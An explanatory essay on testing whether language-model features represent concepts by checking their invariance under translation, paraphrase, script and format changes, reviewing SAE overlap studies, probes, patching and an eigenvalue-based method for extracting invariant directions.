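# Invariance under Translation, Paraphrase and Format Change as a Test for Concept Features in Language Models

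## What it means to call a feature a model's concept

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, one of its aims is to find measurable internal quantities that stand for concepts, such as one that is present when a text is about books, or when one word is the opposite of another. Researchers have found many candidates and need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. One proposed test checks whether a quantity keeps its value when someone translates, rewords or reformats the text, and changes when the meaning changes. A quantity that passes seems to follow the meaning and not the wording, and some would conclude that it is the model's real concept.

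A concept here is a property or relation that texts can express in many forms. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, a study of how models translate single words, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words. BOOK is a concept, and "book" and "livre" are the English and French words for it. A rewrite is a change to a text that is intended to keep its meaning. For example, a prompt might describe a thing with pages that people read and leave the model to name it. The right continuation is "book" in English and "livre" in French. If the prompt is rewritten as a multiple-choice question, with a lemon as option (a) and a book as option (b), the right continuation is "b". All three prompts involve BOOK, but each requires a different output.

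### Inside the model

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the usual design of language models, these vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Anything an early layer computes about BOOK reaches later layers through the residual stream. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, so a head can bring what the model has computed at "pages" or "read" to a position near the end of the prompt. The model then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

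A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and a feature is a measurable component of them. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction. The researcher picks a fixed vector *v*, and the feature's value for an activation *h* is the dot product *h · v*, which is large when *h* has a large component along *v*. A feature can also be a subspace spanned by several directions.

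The other common kind of feature is a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the language model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the original activation from the nonzero numbers. Researchers hope that each entry in the list will stand for a single concept, since any one passage of text involves only a few of the many concepts in a language. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reproduce an example, a unit labeled "Byzantine Empire" that is active on English passages about Constantinople and on French and Spanish passages about the eastern Roman empire. They define a feature as a number and a concept as a qualitative characteristic that we can describe in words. They call a feature interpretable when its values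 correspond to the presence or absence of one concept.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. To build one for BOOK, the researcher collects activations from many prompts, labels each prompt by whether it involves BOOK, and fits the classifier. If the probe also succeeds on new prompts, BOOK is decodable from the activations. However, the probe is not part of the model, so its success doesn't show that any later layer also reads BOOK from them.

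The other methods change the activations and observe the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some activations, and copies them into a run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Their example is "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the activations that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates those that deal with the language and may not affect how the model recalls the fact.

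Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output towards a concept. The best-known example is Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, which made a chatbot mention the bridge whatever the subject. Ablation removes a component or a feature by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average value. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Concept erasure is broader than ablating one feature, because it removes all the information in the activations that a probe, usually a linear one, could use to detect the concept. After BOOK is successfully erased, such a probe could detect it no better than chance.

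A common measure of how much any of these interventions changes the output is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. To calculate it, one multiplies each token's old probability by the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one, then adds up the results for all tokens. The divergence is zero when the probabilities haven't changed. If the model gave "book" a probability of 0.9 and all other tokens together 0.1, and an intervention changes both to 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

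### The two halves of the criterion

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, state the criterion exactly. Let Φ(*x*) be the value of the feature on text *x*. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be paraphrases of each other and *x*₃ a text with another meaning. The feature is invariant if

Φ(*x*₁) ≈ Φ(*x*₂) and Φ(*x*₁) ≉ Φ(*x*₃).

The same formula covers translation and changes of format if *x*₂ is a translation or a reformatted version of *x*₁.

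The second half is needed because a constant would pass the first. A direction along which every activation has the value 7 is stable under translation but carries no information. Real networks contain milder versions of this. A feature that is active at the end of every prompt will hardly change between the English and French prompts about the thing with pages, but it will also hardly change if the prompt describes a lemon instead.

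Invariance within a meaning and change between meanings are both matters of degree, so a researcher has to compare the spread within a meaning to the spread between meanings. The result also depends on which other meanings the researcher tries. Dasgupta and colleagues use near and far contrasts. For the question "What is the official language of France?", a near contrast asks about the national currency of France and a far one about the longest river in South America. A feature that only registers FRANCE would change under the far contrast but not under the near one. Similarly, a feature for PRINTED MATTER looks like one for BOOK until someone compares books with newspapers. More contrasts rule out more alternative concepts, but even perfect invariance provably leaves several candidates.

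### Features that change in a regular way

Requiring strict invariance can also reject features that carry the concept but change in a regular way with the form of the text. Such features are equivariant. *Self-Supervised Learning Based on Transformed Image Reconstruction for Equivariance-Coherent Feature Representation* (2025), a paper on image models, gives the usual definition: a function *f* is equivariant if transforming the input by *t* has the same effect as transforming the output by some corresponding *t*′, so that *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *t*′(*f*(*x*)). Invariance is the special case in which *t*′ leaves the output unchanged.

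The simplest proposal for translation is that changing the language adds a fixed vector. Dumas and colleagues consider a representation of this form, in which the vector for BOOK in French is the sum of a BOOK part and a French part. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) tests a similar equation for facts, in which the vector for "capital of Canada" is an Ottawa part plus an English part, and the vector for the Dutch phrase is the same Ottawa part plus a Dutch part. When the experimenters gave the model blends of the vectors from two languages, its accuracy generally fell between its accuracies in those languages, as one would expect if the parts add up this way.

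Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, measured how well the additive picture fits the way the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, represents 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. For isolated words, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variance and a fixed shift for each language for another 25.7%. Neither part explains the remaining 30% or so, so the additive picture is an approximation. Subtracting the language shifts still made a large practical difference. It raised the ratio of the distance between different concepts to the distance between words for the same concept from 1.15 (chance gives 1.01) to 2.46. An invariance test on the raw vectors would therefore have found almost no shared concept, even though a good part of one was there.

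Equivariance also needs a limit, because if each concept can shift in its own way, any set of vectors can be called equivariant after the fact. The claim is informative only if one rule covers many concepts, for example if a French shift estimated from LEMON and CLOUD also moves "book" close to "livre".

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose a feature passes the test because its activation is high for BOOK in English, in French and in multiple-choice questions, and low for LEMON, NEWSPAPER and the other concepts. Calling it the model's real concept of BOOK conflates three different claims.

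Calling a feature a model's concept can mean that the feature carries the concept, so that its value gives information about whether the text involves BOOK. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares this with the way smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Probes test for this relation. The two-part criterion is stricter because the feature must still give that information when the language or format changes.

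Calling a feature a model's concept can also mean that the model uses the feature, so that the answer "book" depends on it. A feature can carry information that the model doesn't use, just as smoke carries information about a fire whether or not anyone looks at it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for SAE units that are active when a model is about to translate. In each of two models, they found 22 that recurred across four combinations of source, target and instruction language. They then doubled or zeroed each unit and scored the translations. In each model, only one of the 22 had sizeable effects in the expected direction both when doubled and when zeroed.

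The remaining claim, which the definite article in "the model's concept of BOOK" suggests, is that the feature is the only carrier of the concept, or at least the main one. But a network can hold the same information in several places and use only one of them. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) distinguishes function vectors, built from the attention heads that drive a task, from concept vectors, built from the heads whose activity groups prompts by concept across formats. It reports that the two sets of heads barely overlap. A feature can therefore pass the invariance test, and even have some effect on the output, while the model relies mostly on other components to use the concept.

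### What counts as use

The word "use" needs some unpacking of its own, because different experiments test different things under that name.

To test whether a feature is sufficient to produce a behaviour, the researcher patches its value from a BOOK prompt into a LEMON prompt and checks whether the model now answers "book". To test whether the feature is necessary, the researcher patches the LEMON value into the BOOK prompt and checks whether the right answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. Suppose the behaviour depends on a component C that is active only if A *and* B both are. Restoring A alone in a run where everything is wrong doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a correct run breaks it. A is therefore necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only A *or* B, restoring A repairs the behaviour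 and corrupting A does no harm, because B still activates C, so A is sufficient but not necessary.

The second pattern occurs in real models. Some attention heads do little until a researcher disables another head, and then take over its job. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. So an ablation that barely changes the output is weak evidence that the model was not using the feature.

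The third sense, specific to rewrites, is functional interchangeability, meaning that a feature's value from one version of a text can replace its value from another without disturbing the output. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, test this by having a model solve the same mathematics problem in two languages. They find the SAE units active in both runs, swap in the values from the other language, and measure the KL divergence. For BOOK, one would insert the feature's value from the French run into the English run and expect the answer to stay "book". If the answer changes to "livre", the feature encodes the language as well as the concept. If a value from the multiple-choice run makes the model answer "b", the feature encodes the format.

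Interchangeability alone has the same weakness as the first half of the invariance criterion. A feature that the model ignores will pass, because swapping its values never changes the output. The swap is informative only alongside a control that uses a value from a text with a different meaning, which should change the output. Bogdanov and Huang ran this control with values from different problems, and Dasgupta and colleagues ran it with sentences of different meaning.

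### Standards from philosophy

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when a part of a system represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into tests for neural language models. She requires that a pattern of activations carries information about a property, that the system uses this information to perform its task, and that the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

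Harding's test for information is whether a successful probe exists. Her test for use is an idealised form of concept erasure. The intervention has to reduce what every plausible probe can read about the property, since nobody knows how the later layers read it, while leaving the readings of other properties nearly unchanged. The output then has to get worse in a way that fits the property. Harding cites a referee's example in which a model continues "the man with the children" with 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If erasing grammatical number changes these probabilities to 50% each, that is evidence that the model was using number. If the model switches to 99% "was", the intervention has damaged something, but probably not the model's use of number.

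Misrepresentation matters because we want to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. The French word "livre" can mean "book" or "pound". Suppose a model translates *une livre de beurre* (a pound of butter) in a recipe as "a book of butter". If the BOOK feature was high at that point, and lowering it corrects the translation, then the feature misrepresented the text. A test based only on whether the feature's values stay the same across rewrites cannot classify this as misrepresentation.

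*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also leaves out the misrepresentation condition, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. The first objection has some force if the aim is a general theory, but relativity to a task looks like an advantage for the invariance test. Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one changes the model's task, and a feature could well drive the answer in one format and have no effect in the other.

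*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) comes closest to the invariance criterion. It proposes four requirements for counting an internal state as a belief that a sentence is true, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the state matches the truth on settled facts. Uniformity means that the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the state helps determine the output as a belief would. Coherence includes logical consistency and invariance under paraphrase, which means that rephrasing a sentence should leave the belief unchanged.

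Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence is too weak to identify belief, because too many other properties are also coherent, such as "believed by most Westerners" and "true and easy to verify". Rewording "Paris is in France" changes none of these properties. Accuracy has a similar problem. Earlier probes for truth had scored above 80% on a set of common facts, but the set included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

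## Choosing rewrites and counting the features that survive them

Whether a feature passes the invariance test depends on which rewrites the researcher tries. Every rewrite leaves something fixed besides meaning, such as the names in a sentence, its topic or the answer the model should give. A feature that responds to one of these will look as stable as one that responds to the meaning.

### What each rewrite changes and leaves alone

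*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) distinguishes paraphrases that change spelling or format ("7" for "seven"), word class ("they decided" and "their decision"), the nesting of clauses, or the words used for the same content. The milder kinds leave most tokens in place, and even thorough paraphrases keep the language, the script and usually the names. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) instructed a language model to paraphrase 300 English sentences, keeping proper nouns, numbers and technical terms exactly and staying within 30% of the original length. Keeping names avoids changing the meaning, but it also means that a feature for the token "Kennedy" survives every paraphrase of a sentence about Kennedy.

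Translation replaces most tokens but keeps the topic and the rough order of ideas. Names and digits often stay the same between languages with the same script, and cognates such as English "lemon" and Spanish "limón" may share pieces. Translation can also change the number of tokens even when the word counts are close. Karne's English sentences average about 26 tokens, and their Serbian translations in Cyrillic average about 45. If the model has to name something, the expected answer also changes, for example from "book" to "livre", so features that prepare the next word will change even if the BOOK feature does not.

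Changing the script replaces the characters, and so most of the tokens, but keeps the words, their order and the language. In principle this is the cleanest rewrite, but only if people really write the language in both scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and compared the neurons and SAE units most selective for each language. The native and romanised versions shared few of these units. Karne objects that romanised text is largely synthetic and rare in training data, so the conversion makes the text less natural as well as changing its script. Verma and colleagues also selected their units for being tied to a language, so we can infer little from the result about units for concepts. Models do represent script, however. In *The Latin Substrate* (2026),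 probes could barely distinguish native from romanised sentences in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones.

Changing the question format keeps the content words but alters the template and often the answer. In the multiple-choice version of the BOOK prompt, the model should answer "b". If the researcher always lists the book under (b), a feature for the upcoming letter "b" will look like a feature for BOOK. Shuffling the options removes this confound.

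Trivial formatting changes also affect which units are active. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 short prompts and compared the active units of 27 SAEs, from eight models, at the same word before and after each change. Of the units active in either version, the fraction active in both averaged 0.38 when they put the prompt in a wrapper, for example by writing "Prompt:" in front of it, 0.69 when they added stray punctuation, and 0.78 when they swapped a word for another of the same type. One such swap replaced "Maya" with "Olivia" in "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater," which changes who bought the tickets. By this measure, adding a wrapper disturbed the units much more than a small change of meaning did.

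### Invariant relative to what?

Because of these differences, we can call a feature invariant only relative to a specified set of rewrites, *R*. A feature Φ is invariant relative to *R* if Φ(*r*(*x*)) ≈ Φ(*x*) for every rewrite *r* in *R* and every text *x* under study. Adding rewrites to *R* may shorten the list of invariant features but cannot lengthen it.

If *R* is too narrow, keyword detectors stay on the list. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found a related problem in the search for reasoning features. It ranked candidate SAE units in three ways. Under every ranking, single tokens or short-range context explained the vast majority of the top candidates, and none was a genuine reasoning feature.

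If *R* is too wide, the test removes features for real distinctions. English "brother" has no direct equivalent in Korean, which has different words for older and younger brothers, so a translator of "my brother called" has to add information by choosing one. Suppose the translator chooses the word for an older brother, and *R* includes this translation as meaning-preserving. A feature for OLDER BROTHER then fails the test even though it works correctly, because its value is higher for the Korean sentence than for the English one.

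Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, found signs of lexical gaps in the vectors of models trained on Korean and English. They measured how close each emotion adjective's vector was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. The 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives with no single-word translation aligned more weakly than translatable words in 94% of the vector spaces when the source was Korean and in 97% when it was English. These percentages overstate the independent evidence, because the 4,000 spaces in each direction come from only ten combinations of model and vector type and reuse the same few gap words. Still, the result is a reason for caution when running invariance tests on such words, since a feature may change because the translation is inexact rather than because the feature is unstable.

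### Negation

Negation reverses a sentence's truth value while hardly changing its text. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) measured word overlap between pairs of instructions and statements on a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets of words). Reversals scored about 0.72 against the original, while faithful restatements in different words scored about 0.06. A feature that registers only wording would therefore stay stable under a reversal of meaning but change under a faithful restatement.

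Frias studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A widely used kind of safeguard treats two instructions as equivalent if the cosine is high enough. Two sentences that differed only in saying "withhold the study drug" or "administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.96.

To separate wording from meaning, Frias paired each original sentence with four kinds of partner: same meaning in close or distant wording, and opposite meaning in close or distant wording. When the test used only close reversals and distant restatements, the pairs people naturally write, embedding models scored every reversal above every restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. On the balanced set, the chance that a model scored a same-meaning pair above an opposite-meaning one ranged from 44% to about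 82%, where guessing gives 50%. The unbalanced test had made mediocre models look perfectly wrong. The sets are small, with ten pairs of each kind per task, but the same design can be used to test features. A feature for the meaning should keep its value under a distant restatement and change under a close reversal.

Researchers often use embedding models to screen paraphrases before an experiment, but these models can let through a sentence that reverses the original meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. Most general-purpose embedding models did not rate the paraphrase as much more similar to the headline than the negation. Karne also used an embedding filter, then paid native speakers to check for flipped negations, changed numbers and weakened claims. They corrected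 the meaning of 11 of the 300 English paraphrases and 74 of the 300 Serbian ones, all of which had passed the filter.

Negation also changes form between languages. English uses "not", French wraps the verb in "ne ... pas", and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) built pairs of sentences in all four languages that differ only in whether they are negated. They found that the direction separating the two is largely shared across the languages. In 44 cases, the six models they studied translated an explicit Chinese negation as an English opposite or a prefixed word such as "unwilling". A feature for negation should still activate on these translations, which a feature for the word "not" would miss. Features for truth can miss negation altogether. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the truth direction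 of two models tracked whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". Such a feature could pass a translation test while misclassifying a negated sentence in every language.

### Counting shared features

So far the question has been what happens to one feature. Many studies instead ask how much of the whole set of active SAE features survives a rewrite. If *A* is the set active on one text and *B* the set active on the other, their Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both divided by the number in at least one:

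J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Suppose two texts activate 100 features each and share 56. Each text then has 44 features that the other lacks, so the union has 144 features and the overlap is 56/144, or about 0.39. If they share only 23, the union has 177 features and the overlap is 23/177, or about 0.13. The overlap is lower than the share of each text's features that survive because a lost feature is usually replaced by a new one, which enlarges the union. In a middle layer of the model that Karne studied, a text activates only about 22 features, so an overlap of 0.39 would correspond to 12 or 13 shared features.

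A feature that barely clears its threshold counts as much toward the score as one far above it. In the same layer, about 12% of active features were within a tenth of their threshold. The score also depends on the sizes of the sets of active features. If one text activates 100 features and the other 50, the score cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 50 are shared.

Unrelated texts also share features, so the overlap between a text and its paraphrase needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), rarely active SAE features that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase 69% of the time, but they were also active on a paraphrase of some other text 45% of the time. Only the difference of 24 percentage points can be attributed to the texts being paraphrases of each other.

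A feature can also disappear under a rewrite because of a flaw in the SAE rather than anything the model does. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling those that activate a given unit. Of 1,347 units that scored well for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found the texts that failed to activate a unit nearly as close to the originals as genuine examples. SAEs with larger dictionaries did worse on average. One known cause is that a specific unit, such as one for algebra, activates in place of a general one for mathematics.

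Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put compatible adjectives in front of nouns and looked at the units active on the noun. Typically 20% to 60% of the units switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Bolik et al. suspect several causes, and the takeover by specific units explains only part of the change. Overlap was also almost unrelated to human judgements of how typical something is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is of birds. It is therefore risky to use a drop in overlap as a measure of how much meaning was lost.

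### One language in two scripts

Serbian is a better test of script than romanised Hindi, because Serbs use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets in everyday life. Software can convert one into the other letter by letter without losing anything. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Gemma, Google's family of open models, produces entirely different tokens for the two scripts.

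The study used 30 triplets, each with a sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English and both Serbian scripts. Karne ran them through five Gemma models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At three or four layers of each model, an SAE with 65,536 units encoded the activation at each sentence's last token, and Karne computed the Jaccard overlap for each pair.

Averaged over all models, feature overlap was 0.58 between the same sentence in the two scripts and 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, so switching scripts changed the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. However, the table shows a trend with model size. The paraphrase column is averaged over the two scripts, and the last two columns are averaged over both directions.

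| Model size | Same sentence, other script | Paraphrase, same script | Paraphrase, other script | Unrelated, other script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 1B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 12B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 27B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Script mattered more than wording in the smallest model, about as much at 1 billion parameters, and less from 4 billion upwards. The baseline also changed a lot. The same sentence in the other script scored only 0.08 more than an unrelated one at 270 million parameters, but 0.44 more at 27 billion.

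The model could have seen the same news stories in both alphabets and memorised which strings go together. To address this, Karne compared sentences in one script with their paraphrases in the other, a pairing that should rarely occur in training data. These pairs still scored well above the baseline in every model except the smallest, where the difference was modest.

Transliteration preserves meaning exactly, but a paraphrase preserves it only approximately, so some of the features lost under paraphrase may have represented a real difference in meaning. The results are therefore not enough to conclude that the larger models are more sensitive to wording than to script. It also matters which token the features are measured at. If both versions end in a full stop, the last token is the same in both scripts, although the unrelated sentences would then share it too.

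### Separating script, language, wording and meaning

Karne designed a later study, on Gemma-3-27B, to vary these properties one at a time. Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Each sentence has an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, which makes 3,600 texts. Karne again read the features at the last token, but in all 62 layers and with smaller SAEs of 16,384 units.

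| Texts compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English original and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

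The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share little except their subject, yet their feature overlap is three times the baseline. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declines towards the output. An overlap of 0.39 means that a little over half of each text's features survive all three changes, whereas unrelated sentences share just under a quarter.

The results kept the same order in smaller Gemma models and in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but the values differed. In Llama, the overlap between scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73. Larger SAE dictionaries also gave lower overlaps throughout, so overlaps from different SAEs are not comparable. The overlap between languages is probably inflated, because Serbian and Russian are related and have many cognates, which are written here in the same alphabet.

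The baseline is a more serious limitation because it compares only unrelated sentences. A feature for a broad topic such as politics or sport could contribute to the gap between 0.39 and 0.13 just as well as a feature for a specific claim. A stricter baseline would include sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning, such as "The committee voted to approve the budget" and "The committee voted to reject the budget". Karne used a pair like this to teach the native speakers what counts as a change of meaning, but not in the baseline. The result is therefore good evidence that features survive a complete change of form, but much weaker evidence that they encode what a sentence says about its topic.

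### Whether the labels still fit

Most researchers encounter SAE features through labels. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "Olympic athletes". Karne tested whether labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, still apply when a sentence is rewritten. The test used features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. If a label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence.

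At layer 53, the features were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases and 15.4% of Russian originals, but on 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. At layer 16, the four rates were much closer, between 14.8% and 21.3%. The "Olympic athletes" feature, for example, was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. At layer 53, the features were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences, so they were far from random.

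The selection partly explains the English and Russian rates, because it required features to be active on other versions in those languages. It does not explain the gap between the Serbian scripts, because neither script was used in the selection. Karne suggests that this gap reflects training data. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl and Serbian for under 0.3%, and Serbs write online more often in Latin than in Cyrillic.

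Some misses reflect an incomplete label rather than a failure to recognise the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described their feature's strongest examples at least partly, but only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labelled concept, even partly. In the other cases, something else in the sentence had activated the feature in English and Russian. Either way, a feature that looks like a concept when *R* contains English and Russian may not when *R* includes a rarer form of writing.

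### Active together is not used together

Even a perfect overlap would show only that the same features are active on both texts. Mei and Ma trained a linear classifier to recognise harmful prompts from SAE features, then froze it and reformatted the prompts. The change in such a classifier's score is exactly the sum of each feature's change in activity multiplied by its weight. Overlap records only whether a feature switched on or off, so it leaves out the weights and any change in a feature that stays active throughout.

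Their classifier, like any probe, is not part of the language model. In the example with 100 features per text, the model's output might depend on only a few of the 44 that changed, and the overlap would still be 0.39. Karne proposes patching or ablating the shared features in the Serbian results to test whether they contribute to the model's understanding of both scripts.

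## Extracting an invariant component from activations

Counting shared SAE units starts with a fixed set of units and measures how many remain active after a rewrite. A researcher can also search the activations directly for a component that meets the invariance criterion. Dasgupta and colleagues do this by solving a generalised eigenvalue problem, then test the component by swapping it between sentences.

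### Finding the directions

The method starts from one sentence, such as "What is the official language of France?" The researcher writes paraphrases of it and sentences with different meanings, runs them all through the model, and records a chosen layer's activation at the last token. Subtracting the original sentence's activation from each of the others gives two sets of difference vectors, one for changes of wording and one for changes of meaning.

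The researcher then summarises each set in a matrix. If Δ₁, ..., Δₙ are the differences for the *n* paraphrases, then

S_sp = (Δ₁Δ₁ᵀ + ... + ΔₙΔₙᵀ) / *n*,

where "sp" stands for semantic-preserving. S_sc is the same average over the semantic-changing sentences. For any direction *v* of length 1, the number *v*ᵀS_sp*v* is the average squared change in the feature *h · v* when someone paraphrases the sentence, and *v*ᵀS_sc*v* is the average squared change when the meaning changes. An invariant direction should make *v*ᵀS_sc*v* large compared with *v*ᵀS_sp*v*. The directions that do this best are the solutions with the largest λ of

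S_sc*v* = λ(S_sp + ε*I*)*v*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. For a solution of length 1, λ equals *v*ᵀS_sc*v* divided by (*v*ᵀS_sp*v* + ε), so ε stops the denominator from reaching zero.

The researcher keeps the *k* directions with the largest λ, usually 32, and finds perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. These vectors form the columns of a matrix *U*, and the invariant component of an activation *h* is *h*_inv = *UU*ᵀ*h*. Dasgupta and colleagues call the remainder, *h* − *h*_inv, the nuisance component because it should mostly contain information about wording.

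A made-up three-dimensional example shows what makes the ratio large. Suppose S_sc has 9, 4 and 0.09 on its diagonal, S_sp has 1, 4 and 0.001, and all other entries are zero. The solutions are then the three axes.

| Direction | Squared change, new meaning | Squared change, paraphrase | λ with ε = 0 | λ with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 90 | 0.89 |

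Without ε, direction 3 ranks first by a wide margin because paraphrases hardly move the activation along it, even though a change of meaning typically moves the activation ten times as far along direction 1 (3 units against 0.3). Setting ε to 0.1 puts direction 3 last. The ranking of directions 1 and 3 flips when ε is about 0.009, so in this example the choice of ε decides which one counts as the most invariant. Either ranking could be right, because a later layer could amplify the small movements along direction 3 and make them matter, and λ contains no information about later layers.

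Dasgupta and colleagues give 10⁻⁴ as a typical value of ε. At that value, direction 3 in the example would still come first, with a λ of about 82. How strong that value is in a real model depends on the scale of the model's activations.

The number of sentences also matters. Dasgupta and colleagues find the directions for each original sentence from ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning, but activations in most of the models they study have 4,096 dimensions. The ten paraphrase difference vectors span at most ten dimensions. In the other 4,086 or more, the measured effect of paraphrasing is exactly zero and the denominator is just ε, so a direction can look perfectly stable because none of the ten paraphrases happened to move the activation along it. Ten changes of meaning also allow at most ten values of λ above zero, so when they keep 32 directions, at least 22 respond to none of the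 sentences used to find them. This may be why the swap results hardly changed when they kept 1, 10 or 32 directions.

### Swapping the component between sentences

Dasgupta and colleagues' main experiments use ten groups of sentences, on subjects such as cats, calculus and bread. Each group has an original sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with other meanings, of which half are near contrasts and half are far ones. An expanded dataset has 1,400 such groups, or 57,400 sentences. Half the rewrites in each group serve to find the directions and the other half to test them. The nine models have 4 to 16 billion parameters.

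In the swap test, a donor sentence supplies its invariant component to the original:

*h*_new = *h*_original + (*h*_inv,donor − *h*_inv,original).

Dasgupta and colleagues leave the rest of the original activation in place and measure the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the swap. The divergence was 0.034 to 0.052, depending on the model, when the donor was a paraphrase. It was 0.337 to 0.427 when the donor came from the same group but had a different meaning, and 0.974 to 0.986 when the donor came from a different group.

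Dasgupta and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the invariant component governs meaningful behaviour. The results partly support that conclusion. Replacing the component with one from a sentence of different meaning changes the output, so the model does not ignore it. The low divergence for paraphrases adds much less support. The method picks directions along which paraphrases barely move the activation, so the donor and the original have nearly the same invariant component, and the swap adds a vector close to zero. Adding a zero vector would leave the output unchanged whatever the component did. The low divergence mainly confirms that the directions stay stable on paraphrases that were not used to find them.

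The contrast between donors could also come from the size of the swap. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so if donors with another meaning move the activation three times as far as paraphrases do, the divergence should be about nine times as large. The observed factor was between 8 and 10 in every model. A threefold difference in distance corresponds to a λ of 9, and the method selects directions for their high λ.

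Swaps between groups are larger still. In each model, 98% to 99% of the squared distance between the average activations of two groups lay within the 32 invariant directions. Swapping the invariant component therefore replaces almost everything that distinguishes the two groups at the last token, and so will very likely change the next token.

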